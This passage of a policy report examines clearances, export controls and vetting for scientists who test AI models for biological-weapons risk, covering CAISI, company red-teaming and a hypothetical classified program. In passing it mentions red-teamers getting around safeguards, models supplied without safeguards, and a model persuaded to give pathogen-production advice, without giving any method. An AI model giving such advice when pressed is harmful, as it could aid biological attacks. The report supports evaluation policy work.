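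Most of what is now public came out in 2025 and 2026 through investigations into the origin of COVID-19. One known member is Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina. He was a paid member for more than a decade, according to the chairman's summary of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Transcribed Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026). The committee held the second half of his interview in a SCIF.

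In September 2015 the CIA asked the group how often the MERS coronavirus mutated and how likely it was to spread among people, according to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Featured Files* (2026). In January 2020 officials asked Baric to brief the group on the new outbreak in China. These descriptions of the records come from the office of Paul, who chairs the Senate committee and has long criticized the government's handling of the pandemic. They still suggest that the agencies consulted the group on questions that suited its members.

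Declassified emails in ODNI's *Possible reviewers for COVID Origins assessment* (2026) show that the group met every three months at an office in Arlington, Virginia, and that members had to send proof of their clearances in advance. After the pandemic closed offices, the group switched to weekly phone calls, on which members could not discuss classified information. In August 2021 it was due to review the agencies' draft assessment of where the virus came from.

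The records were poor. In March 2023 officials were trying to reconstruct who had attended the early 2020 meetings, using old emails and whatever notes they could find. The note-taker on one call in December 2020 had warned colleagues that the notes missed large sections.

A CIA officer gave the harshest account in *Written Testimony of James E. Erdman III* (Erdman, 2026). He told the Senate committee under oath that the group quickly went beyond its original limits. He said members drafted papers that supported finished intelligence, judged the scientific value of raw reports and did laboratory research on sensitive weapons topics. He also said that the officials in charge waived the usual counterintelligence requirements, and that nobody monitored the conflicts of interest that arose when members advised the government while receiving its research grants.

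Erdman's testimony deserves some weight because he had access to internal records as part of a task force set up by the intelligence director. But he is a committed critic of the officials involved. U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency* reports that he co-founded a group that opposes COVID vaccine mandates. The emails confirm that the experts group had reviewed or was about to review at least one draft assessment, but they don't confirm the waivers or the laboratory work.

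The group lasted at least 15 years, probably because it took little of its members' time and gave several agencies access to people they could not hire. Public records do not make clear whether it still meets.

### JASON

The commission's model for a biology group was JASON, a group of academics who advise the government on science and defense. The Defense Department founded it around 1960, when the physicists who had built the first nuclear weapons were aging and younger ones had few ties to the government. Members receive intelligence briefings, write classified studies and are paid. The commission noted that places were "highly coveted," partly because younger scientists could work alongside Nobel laureates.

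Unlike the experts group, JASON chooses its own members and publishes some of its work. Most members are professors with clearances who do much of their work together over several weeks each summer, so a study need not interrupt their teaching or research. JASON began with physicists and later added biologists.

One of its unclassified reports, *Biodetection Architectures* (2003), examined how the country could detect a biological attack, a problem close to the virologist's. It concluded that covering the whole country with sensors was unrealistic. This advice was unwelcome because the government was then installing air samplers in major cities. Anyone could read and dispute the report's reasoning, which is not possible with the experts group's work.

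JASON has lost sponsors because of its independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit members whom DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over, but in 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the contract, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency became the sponsor. JASON has survived because more than one agency was willing to fund it. A biology group that depends on a single office might find it harder to report bad news.

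### Secret briefings in the bird flu dispute

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on biological research that could be misused. It is mainly an open body and is run through NIH. Its voting members are outside scientists and other experts. Federal agencies also send representatives, and in March 2012 two of them came from the intelligence agencies.

In 2011 the board reviewed two unpublished papers, one from a Dutch laboratory and one from the University of Wisconsin. Both described changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The research was unclassified. The board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

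That compromise proved hard to carry out. Health officials abroad needed some of the missing details to watch for dangerous strains. The research had never been secret, but the government now had to decide who needed to know those details, and it had no workable system for doing so.

The board met again for two days in March 2012. Members read revised papers, heard from the scientists who had written them and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. Attending the briefing would normally have required a clearance. The board then voted unanimously to support publication of the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 to support the Dutch one. Both appeared in full within three months.

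The briefing's effect is unknown because its contents are secret and other things had also changed. The revised papers were clearer about the risks, and the government had just announced a new policy for overseeing such research. In its public explanation, the board said that the revised information did not appear to enable immediate misuse and could help with disease surveillance. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the meeting's organizers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favored publication. The public could assess most of his complaint, but not whether the intelligence officials had also given a one-sided account.

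The briefing showed that an open board can use secret information without becoming secret itself. It took only a few hours in a secure room, and the board still published its votes and main reasons. This arrangement is probably the easiest to copy, provided the members are citizens who already hold clearances.

### Can a few cleared advisers stand in for a wide field?

A few scientists are probably enough for some tasks. In September 2020 a Chinese virologist released a paper claiming that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. In a message among the declassified ODNI emails, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that some of the science looked credible at first. Virologists at the State Department had already read an earlier version and dismissed it as nonsense, and outside virologists said much the same in the press within days. A couple of people with the right background were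 enough to check a written argument, and JASON's history suggests that able generalists can also handle broad questions about what a technology can do.

Relying on a few people is harder to justify when a question depends on practical experience. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological weapons, examined past weapons programs and modern laboratory work in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She found that success often depended on hands-on skill, teamwork and good management, much of which never appears in published methods. Threat assessments tended to focus on materials and information that someone could buy or download, so they could exaggerate how easily a newcomer would succeed. The people who know where an experiment usually goes wrong are often postdocs and technicians, but advisory groups recruit eminent professors. Because so many postdocs are not citizens,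 a cleared group would miss much of this experience.

*Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments* (Vogel, 2013) used the bird flu dispute as its example. Leading flu scientists disagreed about how dangerous the papers were, and intelligence analysts had no reliable way to decide whom to believe. A small group of advisers makes this harder because it may include only one side of a dispute. An analyst could then mistake one adviser's view for the field's consensus.

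Small fields also create conflicts of interest. In March 2020 an official at the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole government, advised colleagues to be very cautious about claims that the new virus was engineered. If a coronavirus specialist they trusted came to support the idea, the official would bring in Baric too. Baric was an obvious choice on scientific grounds, but he had published with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which was at the center of the question, and had sent it mice from his laboratory. He told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that he was required to share the mice with scientists who asked.

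His advice may have been right, but the case shows that the best-qualified adviser may have a personal stake, and that an agency with few cleared advisers has few alternatives. In 2021, officials did consider conflicts of interest when looking for outside reviewers for their COVID-19 assessment. They decided against Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, partly because many people would think he had a conflict. A larger pool of cleared scientists would make such choices easier.

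Erdman goes further and argues that scientists without clearances worked out the origin of COVID-19 faster and more accurately than the agencies did. His argument assumes that the virus came from a laboratory, which is still disputed, so it is weak evidence about the value of cleared advisers in general.

### Does closed review let errors survive?

In May 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency sent nine American and British specialists to Iraq to examine two captured trailers that officials suspected were mobile weapons laboratories. The team reported that the trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons. A day later the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper linking the trailers to biological weapons, and officials repeated the claim for months. The team's report stayed secret until the journalist Joby Warrick revealed it in the *Washington Post* in 2006.

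In that case, the cleared experts quickly got the answer right. The error survived because secrecy kept anyone outside from seeing their report and using it to challenge the official claim.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2023, when a magazine reporter asked whether the Energy Department believed that the COVID-19 virus had been genetically engineered. An official noted in an internal email that the department had changed its assessment that March to say the virus was not engineered, but that this position was still classified. Colleagues suggested sending the reporter to the Energy Department. The public was left with an old or mistaken version of the department's assessment.

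Closed discussion can also discourage people from raising a possibility. According to Erdman, Baric gave officials a slide presentation on January 28, 2020, that included the possibility of a laboratory leak, and two days later, after talking with them, he supplied a version without that slide. Erdman does not say why the slide was removed, and the Office of Senator Rand Paul says that Baric did raise a laboratory origin with the experts group. The removal would be good evidence that closed review can suppress an idea if officials pressed Baric to make it, but it would mean very little if he was only shortening his talk.

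There is also evidence that closed review can work. The State Department's virologists rejected the 2020 paper without help from public debate. Openness does not guarantee accuracy either, since published papers can mislead readers for years. Cleared reviewers may also see intelligence, unavailable to outsiders, that changes the answer.

Even so, officials sometimes prefer open review. In the same exchange about the 2020 paper, one official recommended passing such questions to a consortium of government, university and company scientists who studied the virus's genome, because the questions were better suited to the wider scientific community. This was possible because the paper and the virus's genetic sequence were both public, but it would not have been for a question that rested on an intercepted message.

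Researchers would need to compare drafts from before and after outside review, then check which judgments proved correct, to test the claim properly. The government has not published the experts group's comments on any assessment. When the same reporter asked how much weight each agency had given to outside experts on COVID-19, officials would say only that they had consulted some.

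## Who can take part in testing AI models for biological risk today?

Most of the known testing is unclassified, so a biologist can take part without a clearance or US citizenship. AI companies do much of it, with help from outside scientists and specialist firms, and a small federal center tests some models before their release. The main legal obstacle for foreign scientists is export control, which can stop a company from sharing some test results with its own foreign staff. The government has ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities but has not announced one for biology.

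### How companies test their models

A company's evaluation team usually combines biologists with "red-teamers," who specialize in getting around a model's safeguards. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe four common kinds of test:

- short questions that check what the model knows about biological weapons
- tasks with many steps, in which the model works largely on its own
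- engineering problems that use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones
- long conversations that show whether the model would make an attacker more skillful.

Some outside biologists supply data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for a test called Bio-Probe. GPT-6.2 had to estimate whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis, according to OpenAI's safety document for the model, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model could not have found the answers in published papers. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 could do alone.

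Other biologists write the test questions. The research group SecureBio has built several biology tests, and all the leading developers have cited its work in safety documents for major releases, according to Mueller and Donoughe's *SecureBio AI* (2026). Specialists with doctorates or similar expertise wrote the 542 prompts in one of its newer tests. SecureBio regularly runs this test on models from ten developers to see which prompts the models refuse, according to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). This takes little special access because the models are already on the market.

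Unreleased models are harder to access because the developer decides who may use them. Developers have hired Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio to help with evaluations, and have worked with the British government's AI Security Institute. A university virologist who wanted to test an unreleased model would probably need a contract with the developer or a place on one of these teams.

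Foreign scientists already help test AI models for biological risk. A Brazilian university helped produce a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Biologists at Britain's AI Security Institute also work with SecureBio and share findings with AI companies and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

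Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well scores on such tests predict real-world danger. Hands-on laboratory experience would help answer that question, and postdocs on temporary visas have much of it.

### The federal testing center

The government's main point of contact for AI companies is a center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Originally called the US AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Some of NIST's notices still use the name CAISI.

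CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, covered major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block.

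It is unclear how much of this testing is classified. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models would undergo tests in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements support such tests. Neither source gives the number of classified tests or indicates whether any concerned biology.

CAISI's published mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The most likely arrangement is that CAISI leads the unclassified work and the security agencies join or take over when a test involves classified information, but no public document describes this arrangement.

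Unclassified results can still stay private. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI later published an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, so any such order did not end all publication. But outside biologists may be unable to check CAISI's conclusions about the American models that most concern the government.

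### Other agencies and outside contractors

CAISI also chairs a group of government experts called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. When it began in November 2024, its members came from:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health.

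More than ten agencies had joined the U.S. government's taskforce for testing AI models by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members work together to develop tests, assess risks and try to defeat models' safeguards. Their subjects include chemical and biological security. NIST does not say what clearances the experts hold or how many are biologists. The taskforce draws its members from government bodies, so a university scientist would probably need a job or contract with one of them to take part.

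CAISI can draw on outside organizations. It has a contract with SecureBio for biological research and development, although Mueller and Donoughe don't describe the work. It also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

More is public about its agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. The two signed it in February 2025, and the first test appeared 20 months later. The test covers chemistry, not biology, because the government asked to start there, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts compiled its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Government specialists helped choose the topics, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

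Scale keeps the test data private so that AI models cannot learn the answers in training. The same method could protect many biology tests and would require confidentiality agreements but no clearances. It would not be enough for questions based on intelligence about a foreign weapons program.

Outsiders can most easily influence CAISI's work by commenting on its draft guide to measuring "uplift," which is how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. Commenters need no clearance or contract, and the consultation is open until February 22, 2027.

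| Activity | Who takes part | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Staff, outside biologists and specialist firms | Generally not, but often confidential |
| CAISI evaluations | CAISI staff and experts from other agencies | CAISI leads unclassified tests; its agreements also allow classified ones |
| TRAINS work | Experts from more than ten agencies | Not publicly known |
| SecureBio and Scale contracts | Private researchers, with government input | No known classified part |
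| Test of AI hacking abilities | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security lead | Yes |
| Equivalent test for biology | None announced | Not publicly known |

### The classified test covers hacking, not biology

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities." The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

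The process has three main steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The head of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If it counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their computer defenses.

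The 30 days therefore end when the model goes to selected partners, which may be well before the public can use it. The whole process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

The order does not mention biology, so a model could be very good at designing viruses and not qualify as "covered" if its hacking ability were ordinary. The developer could still let CAISI test that model for biological risk under their separate agreement.

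Around the start of August, the agencies finished a framework for carrying out the order, but they had not published it by the autumn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. At the end of October, the administration refused to release key documents in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

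The government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, so it seems to regard at least part of the framework as classified. The framework could contain provisions on biology, but the order did not require any.

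The secrecy also makes it unclear who will do the testing. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that five Democratic senators asked in August whether independent experts would take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the largest developers, had reportedly seen a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, an opportunity most outside scientists did not have.

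Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers improve their tools, and a biology test could pose a similar risk. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director would both help set the standard and decide which models met it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The federation proposed adding outside assessors. A biology test set up the same way would have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree if the agency in charge had few biologists.

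### What the June memorandum offers

The same month, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defense and intelligence. It gives the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI.

The partnerships may include joint attempts to break AI systems, shared intelligence about threats, joint security research and "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum does not explain what the help with vetting would involve. It could mean checking names against government records or advising a company on whether to give someone access. The memorandum does not promise clearances to company staff or change the citizenship rule.

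Several other provisions could affect who takes part in testing:

- Within 90 days, officials must plan secure computing centers and an AI "test range" for national security.
- Within 120 days, the Office of Personnel Management must begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government.
- In the same period, the NSA and the intelligence director must submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels."
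- A classified annex must deal with sensitive issues.

The 120-day deadlines passed in early October. The memorandum does not mention biology, and the reserve is for "AI talent," so an agency would have to read that term broadly to recruit a virologist who had never worked on AI. The memorandum also does not specify whether members must be citizens, though they would have to be for most classified work.

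The security agencies could later take a larger part in biological testing. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government jobs, lists the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories as candidates to run classified tests. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, the White House science adviser named the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as bodies that might test AI for biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

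### How many AI company staff are foreign?

The best-known estimate, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. The AI companies do not publish their own figures, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

The 70% figure is higher than the share who could not hold a clearance because it includes the many foreign-born researchers who have become citizens. It also includes people born in the United States who studied abroad, such as an American with a degree from Oxford.

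In the federal survey, about half of the foreign-born computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates had become citizens. If the same were true of leading AI researchers, and all of the 70% were foreign-born, roughly 35% of leading AI researchers would be noncitizens. The true share could be higher if AI researchers are younger or arrived more recently than the scientists surveyed, and lower if many of the 70% were born in the United States.

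Even a better figure would not show how many people could work on biological tests. The estimate covers leading AI researchers, including those at universities, but a company's biosecurity team may consist of a few biologists and red-teamers, and there appear to be no public data on their citizenship. A company with hundreds of cleared engineers could still lose the only person who knew a particular family of viruses.

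China is especially important because its citizens face the tightest export rules. Just Security cites a survey by the research group MacroPolo in which 38% of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The survey covers researchers worldwide and records where they studied, not their nationality.

### When sharing a test result counts as an export

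Suppose a British virologist works on a visa at an AI company in San Francisco. A colleague in Washington, an American, has persuaded an unreleased model to give detailed advice on producing a dangerous pathogen, and wants her to judge whether it would work. Nothing about the test is classified. The company still has to work through several questions before he can send her the results:

1. **Is she a foreign person under the export rules?** She is, because she has only a visa. Permanent residents count as US persons under these rules.
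2. **Is the information controlled?** Published information is generally exempt, but a company's confidential test results usually are not. A model could also combine public facts into something new that the rules control.
3. **Which rules apply?** The Commerce Department controls information with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished methods for producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department controls information about biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.
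4. **Is there an exemption for her nationality?** Under the Commerce rules, there probably is. Some biological technology can go without a license to citizens of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Britain belongs to it. The State Department's exemption for Britain, Canada and Australia excludes biological agents.
5. **If she needs a license, can the company wait?** Approval can take a month or more, while companies try to finish a round of tests in weeks. She has to stay away from the controlled material in the meantime.

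Sending her controlled information would be a deemed export to Britain, even though she and her colleague are both in the United States. A deemed export could also occur if she typed the question herself and the model produced the controlled answer.

The two sets of rules and the clearance system treat the same people quite differently:

| Tester | Commerce-controlled biological information | State-controlled biological information | Ordinary clearance |
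|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No license | No license | Eligible |
| Permanent resident | No license | No license | Not eligible |
| British citizen on a visa | Often no license | License needed | Not eligible |
| Chinese citizen on a visa | License needed | Policy is to refuse a license | Not eligible |

A company often can't tell in advance which column an answer will fall into, because it doesn't know what the model will produce. Just Security therefore expects that companies may have to keep Chinese citizens out of tests designed to elicit weapons information. Those citizens could still work on the model in other ways.

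Licenses can last for several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a company that plans ahead could avoid a new delay with each model. The Commerce rules also make an exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense or on stopping the spread of weapons. This exception might help British officials who test American models, but not a British employee of a private company.

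Even American testers face some legal uncertainty. Commerce Department rules forbid US persons from providing services that they know may assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good-faith safety test should not count as such a service, but they want the department to confirm this because employees worried about breaking the rules might avoid the most revealing questions.

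It is unknown how much testing these rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a test that missed a danger because a foreign expert was absent. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to run such tests. OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but it also knows what its own testers have had to leave out.

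Export controls can also encourage developers to test models before release, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its model gave controlled information to foreign users. The controls hinder this testing only when they keep the developer from using the people best able to find such leaks.

### Technology control plans

Defense contractors and universities have dealt with these rules for decades with technology control plans. A plan sets out who may see controlled information and how the organization will secure it, screen and train staff, and check that the plan works.

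An AI company would need to adapt the conventional plan, which can restrict access to a folder of secret designs and record who opens it. An AI model can create controlled information that nobody had stored, so Just Security recommends recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

It also recommends matching the checks to the harm that a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
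- People who use unreleased models or run biological tests would face questions about travel, business and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would undergo the most thorough review, based partly on the guidelines for clearances.

The British virologist would probably fall into the second group. If she passed, the company could let her handle anything that needed no license. To let her handle the rest, it would still have to apply for a State Department license, because a private company cannot waive the law.

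State law complicates deeper checks. Many AI companies are in California, where an employer that uses an outside investigator for certain background reports must tell the applicant, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A company might not want to show an applicant why it suspects a link to foreign intelligence. Federal help under the June memorandum could avoid part of this problem, since the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. But a rejected employee would then find it hard to challenge a mistake.

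### Should companies vet foreign staff or exclude them?

The security case for limiting who can test models starts with the harm one insider could do. Someone with access to an unreleased model whose safeguards are off could ask it for dangerous methods, and someone who copied its weights could give them to another government. The company can't get the methods or weights back once they have leaked. The Chinese government also recruits foreign-trained scientists through organized programs.

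Some people would go further and exclude foreign staff altogether. Administration officials reportedly considered barring them from American companies' most advanced models, until industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Exclusion is simple to enforce and doesn't rely on background checks, which may fail. Even government investigators would find it difficult to verify ten years of someone's life in China, and a company has little chance of doing so.

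On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

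Excluding foreign scientists would also remove expertise that the tests need. Scientists in Switzerland and Britain, for example, helped write a recent paper that exposed ways for AI to get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening, and they helped fix the weaknesses. Few people have this knowledge. Excluding them could leave a company less able to recognize a dangerous answer and encourage some researchers to take their skills to a foreign competitor.

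Nationality is also a poor guide to individual risk. A ban on foreigners would exclude the British virologist but not an American with large debts and a secret contract in Beijing, whom a good check of contacts and finances might catch. Graded vetting is therefore probably better than a ban for biological tests at an AI company, with tighter limits on the few people who can remove safeguards or copy the model's weights.

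It will work properly only if the government clarifies the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want faster licensing and narrow exceptions for approved organizations that test models with specialists from low-risk countries, subject to screening and audits. After the June dispute, Just Security was still calling for a public framework for vetting foreign staff. Without one, a company that plans to release a model in a few weeks has a strong incentive to leave the British virologist out of the test.

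## How would these limits shape a classified program to test AI for biological risk?

About half a dozen biologists who already held clearances could probably produce a secret set of test questions at a national laboratory. A secret laboratory study would need many more cleared people and would probably not finish before a model's release. Either way, program managers would have to get their experts cleared long before knowing which model the experts would test.

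### The program and its assumptions

Suppose intelligence reports describe a technical problem holding back a foreign biological weapons program, and an agency wants to know whether each new AI model could help solve it. The problem is secret, so a test built around it is secret too. No such testing program is publicly known, and the figures below combine published averages with illustrative assumptions.

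| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to each model | 30 days | Assumption; the present window concerns hacking ability, not biology |
| Models to test | 12 a year, one a month | Assumption |
| Citizens and permanent residents among 100 biology postdocs | At most about 41 | 2023 survey |
| Permanent residents among those 41 | 4 to 10 | Assumption |
| Top Secret clearance | 243 days | Average for contractors' employees |
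| Foreign ownership review | 40 weeks | Average from a small sample of companies |
| Cleared biologists needed | 6 | Assumption |
| Secret questions | 200 | Assumption |

The Biden White House planned something similar in a 2024 memorandum. It gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI's predecessor 210 days to produce a roadmap for classified tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, and gave the Energy Department 270 days to start a pilot project. Both deadlines fell in mid-2025, after the change of administration, and it is unclear whether the agencies met them. The Trump White House rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with the one that leaves out biology.

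### How many biologists would be eligible?

Removing four to ten permanent residents from the 41 leaves 31 to 37 eligible postdocs out of 100. If half of the 37 were willing to go through the vetting, the agency would have about 18 candidates. Nearly all would probably succeed, since 98% of applications across all occupations do.

Finding six biologists among 18 candidates looks easy. It gets harder if the test depends on a technique that only a few people in the country have used. The agency would want at least two eligible experts, so that one could check the other's work. If a share *p* of scientists are citizens and *n* of them know the technique, the chance that fewer than two of the *n* are citizens is:

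(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses citizenship rates of 37% for postdocs and 77% for established scientists. The second figure is within the range estimated earlier for all life scientists with doctorates. The table assumes that specialists are as likely to be citizens as other biologists.

| People who know the technique | Chance of fewer than two citizens, if all are postdocs | Chance of fewer than two citizens, if all are established scientists |
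|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 13% |
| 5 | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | 7% | Almost zero |

The citizenship rule is therefore a serious risk for a program that needs recent, hands-on experience in a very small field, but much less of one if a senior scientist's judgment is enough. Some eligible people would refuse to take part, so the real chances of failure are higher than they would be based on eligibility alone.

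### How many models would the program miss?

A biologist who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a model arrived would wait 243 days on average. If the agency tested one model in each 30-day window, she would miss about eight models, or six or seven if she needed only a Secret clearance. An interim clearance could save several months, but experts told LawAI, a law and AI research institute, that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

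An uncleared company would take longer. With a 40-week ownership review, everyone could be ready in 280 days, or about nine windows, if the company's scientists applied for clearances when the review began. If they applied only after the company was approved, the total would be 523 days, or about 17 windows. Getting its own connection to a classified network could take the company even longer, since two years is common for the Secret-level network.

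The agency faces most of this delay only once, because a team that already has clearances can start on the day a model arrives. The agency would therefore have to recruit experts by subject, before it knew which of them it would need to test a particular model.

### A secret question set

If each of the 200 questions takes one expert a day to write and another half a day to check, the test will require 300 days of work, or ten weeks for six people. This estimate may be optimistic, since Scale AI's chemistry test took 20 months to appear, although writing the questions presumably took only part of that time.

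Testing each model would then be fairly quick. If the model answered every question five times, the team would have 1,000 answers to grade. Grading them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or less than four working days for six people. That would leave most of the 30 days to investigate surprising results.

The program also has to get the model onto a classified computer in time. The closest precedent is a nuclear pilot described in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. By November the pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June,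 and it was due to run until February 2025.

The pilot shows that secret testing does not require a laboratory, but it leaves open whether the government can finish a test before a model is released. The nuclear agency also had its own weapons experts, which a biology program would lack.

In a memorandum, the Biden White House called for much faster testing of AI models for nuclear risk, with first results within 30 days of receiving a model. To make that possible, the Energy Department was to build automated tests, an interface for human testers, and the legal and technical means to move companies' models quickly into secure facilities. A biology program would need the same preparation, which could take longer than writing the test questions.

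### A secret laboratory study

A laboratory study can show whether people do better with a model's help, which can't be learned from the model's answers to a question set. If 40 novices attempted a laboratory task for eight weeks, half of them with the model and half without, the study would last 56 days, almost twice the early-access window.

If the task were secret, all 40 novices would need clearances. Top Secret clearances would cost the Defense Department about $250,000 in fees and take eight months. The agency would also need room for the novices in a secure laboratory such as NBACC. Novices who can pass a Top Secret investigation may differ from the people a weapons program would recruit.

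A better design would give the novices an unclassified task with a harmless organism. The novices would need no clearances, so foreign students could take part. The six cleared biologists would compare the results with the intelligence, and vetting those six would cost about $37,000.

This would not work if the choice of task revealed the foreign program's problem. The agency could hide the relevant task among several others, but testing five tasks would take roughly five times as much laboratory work as testing one.

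Secret experiments also invite suspicion. The 2024 memorandum required planners to consider how to keep others from misreading the tests as weapons development. An open laboratory study would help because foreign scientists could see what it involved. It would still take too long to inform a company's decision about whether to release a particular model. Its main use would be to check whether high scores on the question set predict success in the laboratory.

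### Which limit binds first at each host?

The best host depends on which approvals and people it already has.

| Host | What it usually has | Limit that binds first |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Facility clearance, secure rooms and classified computers | Too few cleared biologists in a given specialty |
| University | Specialists, students and equipment | Often its own policy against secret research, then the facility clearance |
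| Biotech company | Specialists and equipment | A sponsor, then the ownership review |
| AI company | The model and the people who built it | Too few cleared biologists, and a stake in the result |

A national laboratory could start soonest, but it might lack the right expert. In 2023, all the federally funded research centers together had at most 127 eligible biology postdocs, in addition to their permanent scientists.

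The virologist would do better to work part-time at the national laboratory than to wait for her university to get a facility clearance. The detector company might also lend a scientist to the laboratory, which could avoid the 40-week review if the agency engaged that person directly.

If 35% of an AI company's staff were noncitizens, the share estimated earlier for leading AI researchers, three or four members of a ten-person safeguards team could not see secret results about their own model. The company would also be judging a product it wanted to sell. Small developers may be at a further disadvantage because, according to Campus Technology, they are likely to have fewer resources for a classified evaluation.

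### Four ways to organize the work

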